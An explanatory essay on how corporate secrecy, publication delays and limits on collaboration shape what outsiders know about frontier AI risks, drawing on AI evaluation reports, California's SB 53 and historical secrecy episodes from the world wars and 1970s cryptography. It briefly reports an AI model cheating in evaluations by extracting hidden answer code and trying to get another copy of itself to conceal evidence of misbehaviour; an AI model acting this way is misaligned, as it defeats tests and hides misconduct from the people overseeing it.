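# How secrecy, publication delays and limits on collaboration affect what is known about AI risks

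## How findings leave an AI company and what can stop them

A handful of companies, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, build frontier models, the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. Much of what anyone knows about the dangers of these models begins as a test result or an incident inside one of those companies. The finding may then reach other researchers, governments and the public, or it may stay inside the company. Shared understanding of a risk, meaning what people outside the company can know and check, usually lags behind what the best-informed company knows and may leave some things out altogether.

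Some of the lag would exist without secrecy. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, points out that companies use new models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking ability, for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Other models may never be released. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits in August and September 2025. Seventeen of them expected models with advanced coding or research ability to become increasingly internal to companies or governments. The sample is small (182 people were invited), but the reasons given are plausible. Twelve interviews included the argument that release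 would help competitors, and ten included the argument that computing power used to serve customers is unavailable for research. Ten also included the main counterargument, that companies need revenue and have investors to satisfy.

### The route of one finding

Suppose a tester at an AI company discovers that an unreleased model can talk a novice through a laboratory step that used to need a trained virologist, and tells a manager. The manager can reasonably ask for a second test, since a single surprising result may be a mistake. The manager can also restrict the write-up to a few people, or not pursue the finding at all. Some organisations have a formal review at this point, ranging from a checklist to an approval process with several stages. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and researchers together, observes that these reviews face conflicting incentives, because publishing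 can build a reputation while caution and competitive advantage favour keeping findings private.

If the tester wants to write a paper, the company's research leadership can refuse permission or delay the paper. Outsiders can also hinder publication. In one of Partnership on AI's scenarios, a team withholds its training data for safety reasons, and a conference rejects the paper because its rules require open data.

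The finding might instead appear in the safety report that a company issues with a new model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, now requires a developer to publish a transparency report before deploying a frontier model. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. The developer writes the summary itself. The developer must also follow its own published plan for managing risk, but *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that the law sets no minimum standard for that plan.

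If the company keeps the virology model for its own use instead of releasing it, it does not have to publish a report. An early version of the bill would have made risk assessments of internal models public. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, legislators removed this provision, and large developers instead send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

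Findings can also get out through an outside evaluator. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, published a report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It did the work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text (METR, 2026). The two organisations had an informal understanding that the review would look only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as "robust formal oversight". The known uses of this power have been minor. After METR's earlier report on GPT-5, Lucas Sato, a staff member, wrote that METR had removed details of a checklist of assurances, some long extracts from the model's reasoning, and context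 about an interim report, and that none of this affected the conclusions.

Companies can influence what an evaluator publishes even without a veto. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies received a draft one week ahead for notice, not approval. METR nevertheless left out some supporting details without marking the omissions, and acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had affected the design of the process. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on companies for access. Of the fifteen evaluation reports in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, twelve were partnerships with the developer. The other three concern models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. An evaluator can test a public model without the company's goodwill, but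 by then it is too late for early warning.

Under SB 53, developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the regulator, the Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), these incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized and loss of control of a model resulting in death or injury. An incident also counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The virology result fits none of these categories, because it came from a test and nobody was harmed. It would reach the state, if at all, in the confidential summaries.

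California officials may pass an incident report they receive to the legislature, the governor, federal agencies or other state bodies, but must first consider trade secrets and security, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that such reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist cannot get one with a records request.

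When the other routes fail, a finding can still leak. Several of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed doubted that companies could keep a lead secret for long, given staff who change employers, espionage, and rivals who make the same discovery. Employers deter leaks mainly through confidentiality agreements and the threat of dismissal. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but the Assembly's analysis shows that contractors lost their protection during drafting, so an outside specialist hired to probe the virology model would have less protection than the tester. The essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* calls for much stronger protection, arguing that the public otherwise has little assurance that companies follow their own policies. Leaks are also a poor way to learn technical facts, because they tend to omit the method and the company may be the only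 party able to confirm them.

### Four kinds of restriction

These obstacles differ in what they do to other people's knowledge. It helps to keep four of them apart.

A delayed finding reaches outsiders unchanged but later, and until then they plan with outdated information. A company may hold a result until defences are ready, announce a release date in advance, or release the work in stages and watch what happens. An embargo, such as Google DeepMind's six-month one, delays a finished paper for a fixed period.

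Selective disclosure means publishing some results and withholding others because of what they show. OpenAI has faced this accusation over its economic research. The published record can mislead even if every item in it is true, and readers can't correct for this by waiting or by reading more papers from the same source.

Companies can have legitimate reasons to withhold findings. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, proposes three levels of disclosure for biological safety tests in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. The public would get the research question, the general method, the main findings and the limitations. Trusted experts and agencies would also get fully specified threat models and detailed analysis. Specific weaknesses of a model would go only to people who can act on them, at least until the weakness is fixed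 or a set time, perhaps twelve months, has passed. How much is disclosed can also depend on the result. Some experts the Forum consulted want more openness when a company claims its model lacks a dangerous ability. When a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk.

That is a reasonable precaution against misuse, but the public record would then contain detailed evidence of harmlessness and only thin evidence of danger, and anyone who judged by the volume of published detail would be too reassured. A company could reduce the distortion by publishing a list of every test it ran, including those whose results it withholds. The Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends something similar in a post that UK AISI, its British counterpart, summarises. It says evaluators should state their aims and methods clearly and withhold only sensitive details,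 such as datasets on chemical or biological hazards. The institute calls this "selective disclosure" too, but here it means withholding details because they are hazardous, not because a result is embarrassing.

Limits on who may examine a model prevent outsiders from checking some claims about it. Independent auditors typically get only the interface that any paying customer gets, and rarely see training data or code, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. They may not get even that for models used only inside the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that a report on such a model is hard to confirm beyond what the developer chooses to disclose, but says developers have only weak incentives to mislead. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good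 faith. Honest overconfidence, which a ban on lying does not address, is therefore probably a bigger worry than outright fraud.

Limits on who may work together can hinder discoveries that depend on information from more than one group. Two companies might each see the same odd behaviour in their models and attribute it to a quirk of their own training. Only somebody who saw both cases would recognise a pattern. Confidentiality can separate researchers in this way even inside an evaluator. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a rule that only the researchers on a given evaluation may see what the model produces, while everyone else in the organisation knows the model by an animal codename. METR probably has to accept this arrangement to get access at all, but it makes informal comparison between models harder. The loss is difficult to measure because nobody can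 count the discoveries that two groups would have made together.

### How much a delay hides

The effect of delay, by contrast, is easy to put in numbers, at least under simple assumptions. Suppose that some measured ability doubles every D months, so that its level at time t is

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(t/D).

If publication takes L months, then a reader at time t learns the level at time t − L. The private frontier therefore stands above the last public one by a factor of

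C(t) / C(t − L) = 2^(L/D).

If an AI ability doubles every twelve months, it grows by a factor of about 1.4 during a six-month publication delay. The factor is 2 if the ability doubles every six months, and 4 if it doubles every three. A waiting period that does little harm in a slow field can therefore do considerable harm if progress speeds up.

These factors describe the gap on the day of publication, but the gap keeps growing until the next figure is published. If that happens P months later, the gap just beforehand is a factor of 2^((L+P)/D), where L is the publication lag and D is the doubling time, both in months. With a six-month lag, three months between publications and a doubling time of three months, the gap reaches a factor of 8.

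The calculation assumes steady exponential growth. If growth speeds up, outsiders who work out D from published results will use an outdated doubling time and underestimate the gap. If progress stalls, they will overestimate it. The calculation also needs a scale on which doubling an ability is meaningful. METR uses one such scale, the time horizon, which is the length of task (in the working time of a human expert) at which a model succeeds half the time. Its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how uncertain this measurement can be. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted those attempts as failures and above 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered neither number robust. They differ by a factor of more than 20, which is much larger than the factor of 2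 or 4 in the example. In a case like this, access to the runs would help outsiders more than prompt publication of the number.

Delays in sharing findings may affect outsiders' opinions as well as their data. All the company researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues took part in regular discussions at work about AI that improves AI, while the academics were more sceptical and some had hardly considered it. One former company researcher attributed the difference to first-hand experience of how fast models had improved. It could also arise because people who already believe in the idea are more likely to join the companies, or because the companies need to impress investors. The divide suggests that the two groups are reasoning from different evidence, but it does not establish that the insiders are right.

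### The case for openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes several kinds of openness that have different consequences. A developer can be open about its science and source code, its safety techniques, its models' capabilities, or its goals and plans.

Bostrom's best argument for letting outsiders in is that developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about performance. They can see when a model fails to write working code, but a model with a hidden dangerous tendency may look perfectly well behaved. If insiders lean towards optimism, it will distort their beliefs about safety most, and outside criticism will do the most good there. This difference matters because secrecy stops outside experts from making a system more powerful as well as from making it safer. Outsiders may also care more about safety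 as a public good, since they have less to gain from a more powerful product.

The argument holds only if outsiders can see enough to find a mistake and are either less biased than the insiders or biased in a different direction. The ordinary customer interface may not show them enough. Bostrom also admits that if a group is exceptionally conscientious, openness could worsen the overall motives by bringing in people who care less.

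Publication lets others check a result and also do follow-on research, meaning later work that builds on it. If the virology finding were made public, other developers could test their own models for the same ability, and biologists could look for the point at which a safeguard would work best. Bostrom argues that openness about capabilities would also give governments and others early warning, which would help them prepare, and that this requires information about what a project can do and plans to do, but not code or technical detail. He also sees costs, because such openness would make it easier for a government to take over a leading project, which may or may not be welcome, and would intensify the race on some models of competition.

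### The case for restriction

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The harmful part may be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. It may also be a general idea, because knowing that something is possible can lead a capable person to work on it. Drawing attention to a particular danger can also help an attacker, who would otherwise have to search for a good option among countless ways to do damage. A report that ranks dangers more accurately is therefore also more useful to an attacker. Concealment carries its own risk, since an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable.

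Bostrom's catalogue also includes the risk that a rival firm obtains a company's intellectual property, which harms the company. The public has some interest in preventing this, because firms that cannot profit from their ideas may invest less in research, but it has a much greater interest in keeping a pathogen out of circulation. Companies can present commercial secrecy as protection of the public, as in Partnership on AI's hypothetical firm whose restrictive policy protects its intellectual property "under the guise of social responsibility". Outsiders cannot tell from a blacked-out paragraph whether it protects the public or the company.

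The argument about racing is more serious. Bostrom reasons that if every developer has the same algorithms, the leaders will be closer together when very advanced AI arrives. Suppose that a safety mechanism needs six months of work after the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a year's lead could do that work and stay ahead, but one with a lead of a few weeks could do it only by letting a less careful competitor overtake it. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that one of them will go ahead without the safeguard. The argument depends on the published information narrowing the gap at that late stage. Bostrom allows that if advanced AI is still far off, today's results will have spread by then anyway, so openness now does little harm. The argument also depends on the leader using its lead for safety, because secrecy doesn't improve safety if the company races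 regardless.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), the most careful treatment of misuse, examines whether a given publication helps attackers or defenders more. How much it helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they could apply it. Publication therefore makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are competent enough to use a result but not to discover it. Defenders benefit more or less depending on whether they already knew of the danger, whether an effective defence exists, and how hard it is to put that defence in place everywhere.

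Shevlane and Dafoe's framework explains why computer security researchers usually favour disclosure. Software flaws are comparatively easy to find, so attackers may well discover them anyway, and the maker can often write a patch within weeks and distribute it over the internet. Disclosure helps defenders less in other fields. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Plans for a uranium centrifuge do not help people build better bunkers against nuclear attack. Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI often resembles these harder cases because it tends to exploit social habits. Criminals had recently used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and a software patch cannot stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Defenders may also gain little from publication because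 they are often large technology companies whose own researchers would probably have had the same insight.

They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. They do not weigh the other benefits of open science, so this conclusion does not justify secrecy in general. They also reject the common excuse that someone else will publish soon anyway, and argue that researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

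For the virology model, the framework favours holding back the prompts and laboratory detail, which would be most useful to people in the Goldilocks zone. It gives much less reason to hide the ability's existence from governments and other developers, because they would have to prepare a defence.

The risk of misuse is a weak reason to withhold findings about a model's own misconduct. OpenAI, for example, told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. It is hard to see how a criminal would use this knowledge. The defence is largely to fix the model, which other developers can attempt only if they know what to look for. There is still some reason to be careful with details, because a published test can end up in the training data of later models, which spoils the test. But a company that wants to withhold such a finding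 must rely mainly on its commercial interests or the danger of a race. Bostrom takes that danger very seriously, yet he considers openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided that it does not reveal too much else, and urges developers to share what they know about the risks.

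## Scientific boycotts and secret research in the two world wars

The losses from restricting research are easiest to estimate when an outside event cuts off one group of researchers but not a similar group, because the two can be compared afterwards. Economists call such an event a natural experiment, and the world wars produced two useful ones. Scientists split into hostile camps after 1914, and a programme kept thousands of American inventions secret in the 1940s. Physicists also stopped publishing about nuclear fission in 1940. That episode has no comparison group, but many of the letters and telegrams survive, so historians can follow who knew what.

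### The break between Allied and Central scientists

Before 1914, scientists published their best work in international journals and met at international congresses. The First World War split them into two camps, the Allies, including Britain, France and later the United States, and the Central Powers, led by Germany. Chemists on both sides developed poison gas, and 93 German intellectuals signed a manifesto defending their army's conduct in Belgium. Allied scientists then founded the International Research Council, which kept scientists from the Central countries out of most international meetings after the war. This boycott weakened over time and ended in 1926.

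Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured how much contact the two camps lost. Harvard's librarians stamped each journal issue with its arrival date. A German journal of analytical chemistry took about 26 days to reach them before the war, about 500 days in 1917, and still about 100 in the early 1920s. The British journal *Nature* took 10 days before the war and 27 during it. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven from 1915 to 1918. In 1919 every international conference excluded Germans, and about half still did in 1924 and 1925.

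Scientists also cited far less recent work from the other side. Relative to citations of research from home, the share of references to recent enemy research fell by 0.22, or about 85% of its prewar level. Citations to enemy research from before the war did not fall, as they presumably would have if scientists had been refusing to cite the enemy out of spite. Iaria and colleagues conclude that most scientists did not know about the new work.

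Reduced contact between the two camps did not necessarily harm science, because two communities working separately might have tried more ideas between them. The titles of their papers did become less alike. To find out whether science suffered, the three economists followed 8,734 scientists who held university posts by 1914 and counted their papers in leading journals each year from 1905 to 1930. They compared fields within each country according to how much each field had relied on foreign research before the war. The war affected countries in too many ways to compare countries with each other.

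American biochemistry and biology illustrate the method. Germany led the world in biochemistry, and 32% of American biochemists' prewar references to frontier research were to work from the Central camp. The figure for American biologists was 6%, because much of the best biology came from the United States and Britain. Both groups worked in the same country during the same war, but the biochemists lost access to far more of the research they relied on.

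Frontier research here means papers in the top 1% of their field by citations, counted up to the present. In simplified form, the estimate is

change in a scientist's yearly output after 1914 = β × (prewar share of references to enemy frontier research),

where output is in standard deviations and the comparison is with scientists who relied on frontier research from home. The full calculation also allows for each scientist's usual productivity, for career stage and for events that affected everyone in a given year. The estimate of β is about −1.7. If a field had ten percentage points more of its references in enemy frontier work, and correspondingly fewer in frontier work from home, its scientists' output fell by a further 0.17 standard deviations.

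As a result, American biochemists published about 0.15 fewer papers per person per year than biologists, a reduction of a third. Italian physicists, who had relied unusually heavily on enemy research, published about 55% less than scientists would have in a field that had used only frontier work from home. The estimated effect is less than half as large when the frontier includes the top 3% of papers instead of the top 1%, which suggests that a small number of papers mattered a great deal.

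The quality of the work declined too. Iaria and colleagues identified papers that probably earned their authors a Nobel Prize nomination. In fields that depended on foreign research, a scientist's chance of writing such a paper in a given year had been about one in a thousand before the break, and the estimated fall was just as large. A sample of 234 nominees is too small to conclude that these papers disappeared entirely, but a decline is consistent with the other evidence.

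To measure novelty, the economists counted words that had never before appeared in the title of a scientific paper, such as "isotope" and "hormone". American biochemists introduced 0.07 standard deviations fewer of these words than biologists. To see whether technology also suffered, the economists searched American patents from 15 to 30 years later for the new words. One of them, "magnetron", the name of a device that later improved radar and powers microwave ovens, appears more than 9,500 times. Biochemists fell behind by 0.05 standard deviations on this measure. Both effects are modest for an average scientist, but most scientists never coin a word that any inventor uses, so the average includes a few large losses.

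Several checks make it less likely that the war hurt these fields in some other way. The results hold when the economists leave out chemists, who did the most weapons research, and when they allow for each country's war deaths. Scientists who relied on foreign research did not die in unusual numbers. The pattern also appears within the United States alone, where there was no fighting, although the evidence there is weaker because it covers only eleven fields. More awkwardly, scientists who relied on frontier research from friendly foreign countries seem to have lost about half as much as those who relied on enemy research, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish that the two losses differed.

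The study also cannot separate the effect of late journals from that of lost conversations, because both happened at once. By 1927, German journals were reaching Harvard almost as quickly as before the war, yet the fields that had depended on enemy research had not caught up by 1930. Perhaps personal contacts took longer to rebuild, or perhaps researchers who had missed several years of progress had trouble getting back to the forefront of their fields. Either explanation would mean that a delay can keep slowing research after it ends.

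### American patent secrecy orders

In July 1940 the US Congress allowed the Patent Office to order inventors to keep an invention secret if disclosure might be "detrimental to the public safety or defense". The Office then suspended the application. Anyone who revealed the invention risked two years in prison. Inventors could not appeal, but they could offer the invention to the government and seek payment later. Any one of the four agencies that advised on the orders could impose secrecy, but all four had to agree to lift an order early. A 1945 letter describes a natural tendency to "play it safe" and leave the orders in place.

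Officials issued about 11,200 secrecy orders during the war, covering roughly one patent application in 25. In the peak year, orders covered more than half of the applications in radar and cryptography. At the end of November 1945, the Patent Office cancelled nearly all the orders at once, apart from those on atomic energy. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used archival records to trace what happened to about 8,500 of the affected applications. He left out the patents of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, because most of them stayed secret for much longer.

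A simple comparison of secret and ordinary patents would give the wrong answer. Reviewers chose important inventions, and secret patents eventually received about two and a half more citations from later patents than others of the same type and age, on an average of 4.6. It would look as if secrecy had made them more influential. Gross got around this problem by using the mass cancellation. An invention that entered the system in 1940 could spend five years in secret, but one from the spring of 1945 spent only a few months. He therefore calculated

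effect of shorter secrecy = (secret − open patents filed in 1945) − (secret − open patents filed in 1940),

always comparing patents in the same technical class. If reviewers favoured important inventions equally throughout the war, that preference cancels out. As a further check, he looked at some 13,000 patents that officials had formally considered for secrecy and decided to leave open.

The follow-on effect appears among inventors and firms without research contracts from the government's wartime science agency. Their secret patents filed in 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely than comparable open ones to receive any later citation. For patents filed in 1945, the gap had shifted 12.9 points in favor of secret patents, about 15% of the average chance of a citation. Patents that officials considered making secret but left open show no such pattern. Patent examiners rather than inventors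 chose most citations in this period, so a citation indicates that someone later invented something closely related, whether or not they had read the earlier patent.

There was no detectable effect for government contractors or for all patents taken together. Contractors could ask permission to show a secret invention to military suppliers, and this limited sharing may have kept follow-on work going. Contractors may also have differed in other ways, for example in having the government ready to buy whatever they made.

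Citations appear on printed patents only from 1947, so Gross ran a second test on new technical words in patent titles. Words from inventions kept secret for long periods spread less than words from those kept secret briefly, although the test involves fewer than a hundred words from secret patents. The citation gap was clearest among inventions filed three or four years later and then faded. Roughly one generation of work that would have built on the secret inventions was lost, though the inventions themselves were not permanently forgotten.

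The orders also reduced firms' later patenting. After the war, a firm whose wartime applications in a technology had all been made secret was roughly 25 to 30 percentage points less likely to patent in that area than a firm with almost no secret applications there. The difference lasted until at least 1960, and small firms and those without government contracts accounted for most of it. Some of these firms may have kept inventing without applying for patents, but Gross considers this less likely because large firms would then have reacted more strongly than small ones.

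The evidence on commercial use comes from a single company, the chemical manufacturer Du Pont. Gross searched five editions of its product catalogue for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in wartime patents. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 there was no significant difference between the two groups. The delay in selling the products is fairly clear, but customers may have had substitutes in the meantime, so the harm to the public is uncertain.

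The secrecy orders seem to have kept the technology out of print, with help from other military security rules in force at the same time. New terms from secret patents were no more common than other new terms in open patents and books until 1945, when their use jumped. This is good evidence about publication, but it doesn't show whether spies obtained the technology. Gross also could not establish the orders' total effect on American invention, because the technologies with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, and there was no unaffected group to compare them with.

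### The physicists who stopped publishing

The secrecy around the atomic bomb began before any government asked for it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried since the early 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split further atoms, could produce an enormous explosion. When news arrived in January 1939 that neutrons could split uranium, he urged physicists outside the dictatorships to keep their results to themselves. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!"

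*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs what followed, using letters, telegrams and interviews. By March, Fermi and Szilard had found that splitting uranium does release neutrons, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publication. Szilard's circle proposed that physicists send papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but that the journals not print them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists promised their support.

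The plan failed because Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. Joliot believed in open science, and he doubted that everyone would keep to an agreement that two refugees seemed to be promoting on their own. If rivals published first, his group might also lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. A news agency had wrongly reported that Americans had already announced the French result, so it no longer seemed secret. In April 1939 the group estimated in a paper that each splitting atom released three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. One warned the British government, and three in Germany sent two separate letters to the authorities there. Official research began in both countries.

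A year later the physicists tried again to restrict publication of fission research. In April 1940 an American admiral told Szilard that the scientists could censor themselves however they liked, but the government would do nothing. That June, as the French army collapsed, the physicist Gregory Breit wrote to journal editors proposing that a committee review every fission paper before publication. The committee would let harmless papers through and circulate sensitive ones to a few researchers, then eventually publish the sensitive ones with their original dates so that authors kept credit. Within weeks the system covered all American fission research. Britain, France and Germany, already at war, had been withholding such work since the autumn of 1939.

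Two of the papers that American physicists held back in 1940 were especially valuable. In one, Louis Turner of Princeton described how a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, that would also split. He had not realised that this was the easiest route to a bomb. In the other, Fermi and Herbert Anderson reported a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use it to slow neutrons and keep the reaction going. German scientists made their own measurement later that year, wrongly concluded that carbon would not work, and turned to heavy hydrogen, which they never got enough of.

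Weart suggests that publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is speculative but reasonable, and it is probably the best argument for secrecy in any of these episodes. But withholding the figure also misled allies. The French physicists who escaped to Britain preferred heavy hydrogen, and their British colleagues followed them in regarding carbon as a poor choice. The American result could have corrected them too.

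### What the silence told a Soviet physicist

In February 1941, the Soviet scientist V.A. Maslov used recent research, most of it published abroad, to argue that a chain reaction was possible (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, 1941). The following year Georgy Flyorov, a physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, looked through new foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. According to a short popular account, Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons. He wrote to Stalin and urged him to resume research and build a bomb.

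Flyorov could draw this conclusion because he knew what should have been there. His reasoning can be put as a rule of probability:

odds of a secret programme after seeing silence = odds before × (chance of silence with a programme ÷ chance of silence without one).

Suppose he had put the probability of a secret programme at one in five, or odds of 1 to 4. If silence was ten times as likely with a programme as without one, the odds become 10 to 4, a probability of about 71%. A newspaper reader who did not follow physics journals would not have noticed the silence. American newspapers had carried stories about uranium explosions in 1939. After 1940, a foreign specialist could make a good guess about whether the idea had come to anything, but the public had no way to find out.

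Silence is an unreliable clue, however, because it can have several causes. In a related case, Americans did not respond to a Soviet discovery in the field, which reportedly helped persuade the Soviets that an American bomb was under way. But Stalin's 1939 pact with Hitler was another good reason for Americans not to reply, as JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, notes. Flyorov was right, but the same reasoning could have led another country into an arms race against a programme that did not exist.

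His letter was also only one cause of the Soviet project. The Wilson Center, a research institute that publishes Soviet documents, attributes Stalin's small initial programme of late 1942 to early 1943 to pressure from his scientists and intelligence reports about the British and American work. The missing papers could show that a programme probably existed, but not how to make plutonium or what to use in a reactor. The Soviet Union relied partly on espionage for that kind of detail. *Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria* (1944) reported that state security was still gathering detailed information about uranium work abroad.

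### How far the results apply to AI companies

Of these cases, only the patent orders came from a state. Scientists organised the boycott and the fission committee themselves, which makes both relevant to AI companies that restrict themselves. The committee in particular resembles a company's publication review, because specialists decided which of their colleagues' results to hold back.

A more important difference is who benefits from the secrecy. A patent order stopped a firm from selling its own invention, which helps to explain why some firms left the field. An AI company that withholds a method can still use it and sell the results, so secrecy may make its research more profitable. Gross's findings on investment and commercial use therefore probably do not apply to AI companies. His finding on follow-on research is more likely to apply, because outsiders cannot build on an unpublished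 result, whoever is withholding it.

Companies also have less control over others than the physicists of 1940 did. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through one journal, the *Physical Review*, so its editor could make a voluntary scheme effective. No journal has a similar role in AI, where companies can publish on their own websites, and a single developer can end an informal agreement by releasing its results, as Joliot did. This is a reason to doubt that one company could keep a finding secret for five years by not publishing it.

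The difference in speed means the old estimates could understate or overstate the harm secrecy does in AI. A secrecy order on a patent filed in 1940 delayed publication by about two and a half years. If an AI ability doubled every six months, the same delay would leave outsiders behind by a factor of 32. But a fast field with several strong competitors may rediscover a result sooner, and then withholding it does less harm. The French and American groups found the neutrons from fission within weeks of each other, without cooperating. The length of a delay in months probably matters less than how it compares with the time others need to rediscover the result.

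Academics who study the risks of frontier models rely on a handful of companies at least as heavily as American biochemists relied on Germany. But academics can test a released model directly, while the biochemists had no comparable access to German research. The comparison therefore best fits models that companies use only internally, since outsiders have access to neither the papers nor the models. Even for those models, the one-third loss among biochemists is not a forecast, because it comes from university scientists who waited for printed journals. More recent natural experiments are closer to present conditions, such as those in studies of the China Initiative, a US programme of prosecutions that affected research ties with China.

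The concentration of the losses is more likely to apply to AI than their exact size. Iaria and colleagues found that access to the top 1% of papers mattered most, and that output fell five to fifteen times as much, in absolute terms, among the more productive half of scientists as among the rest. In the fission case, too, much of the protection came from withholding a few papers. A company might therefore hope to withhold only its most dangerous results and publish everything else at little risk.

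People often cannot tell which results those are. The economists could identify the top 1% only by counting a century of citations. Turner did not see that he had described the easiest way to make a bomb. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards plutonium because they had not connected it with fission. Reviewers inside an AI company would face the same difficulty, and a cautious rule that restricted every doubtful result would also restrict much of the research that outsiders need most.

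The measured outcomes (papers, new words and patents) show how much science and technology people produced, but not how much they knew about risk. Someone who worries about dangerous AI might welcome less science and technology. The closest evidence about risk comes from the French paper of April 1939, which prompted one physicist to warn the British government and three others to alert the German authorities. Private warnings to selected governments might have alerted Britain without alerting Germany. Szilard's proposal that spring did not include such warnings, since it provided only for physicists to send manuscripts to other physicists.

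## Discoveries in cryptography kept secret in the 1970s and in 2026

The physicists of 1940 kept their fission results out of print for about five years, but cryptographers have kept some discoveries secret for decades. Two from the 1970s are old enough that former insiders have explained what they knew. Outsiders eventually made both discoveries too, so we can measure how far behind they were. Outsiders can't yet measure this for the weaknesses in internet cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026.

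### The hidden reason for the design of DES

In the early 1970s the US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) wanted a standard cipher to protect unclassified government data. IBM submitted a design in 1974. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, reviewed the design, and the Bureau published it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

DES scrambles 64 bits at a time in 16 rounds. Each round mixes half of the bits with part of a secret 56-bit key and looks up the result in eight small tables, the S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. The cipher's security depends on these tables, because an attacker could undo all the other steps with simple algebra.

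Differential cryptanalysis attacks such a cipher with pairs of messages. The attacker arranges for the encryption of two messages, x and x′, that differ in chosen bits, and follows the difference through the rounds. Mixing in the key does not hide it, because

(x ⊕ k) ⊕ (x′ ⊕ k) = x ⊕ x′,

where k is the key and ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit, giving 1 wherever they differ. Only the S-boxes make the difference hard to predict, and they do so imperfectly, since some output differences are more common than others. If a chosen difference follows a predicted path through nearly all the rounds with probability p, the attacker needs roughly 1/p pairs to find one that did. That pair reveals part of the key, because only some keys are consistent with it.

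Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two Israeli cryptographers, presented the attack in 1990 and extended it to the full 16 rounds in 1992. DES turned out to resist it surprisingly well. The best path they found costs the attacker something only in every other round, where the difference survives with a probability of about 1/234. It has to survive six of these rounds, so

p = (1/234)⁶ ≈ 2⁻⁴⁷.

The attacker would need about 140 trillion chosen messages, roughly a petabyte of text. If the difference had passed through the S-boxes one time in 16, about 17 million pairs would have been enough. Biham and Shamir also found that small changes to the S-boxes could make DES much weaker, which suggested that the designers had known about the attack.

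In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994), Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team that designed DES, confirmed that the team knew of differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and chose the cipher's S-boxes to resist it. One rule required two inputs that differ in a single bit to give outputs that differ in at least two, so that small differences spread quickly. Another limited how often any input difference could lead to the same output difference. IBM kept these rules secret after discussions with NSA, because publishing them would have revealed an attack that worked against many other ciphers and taken away the United States' advantage over other countries.

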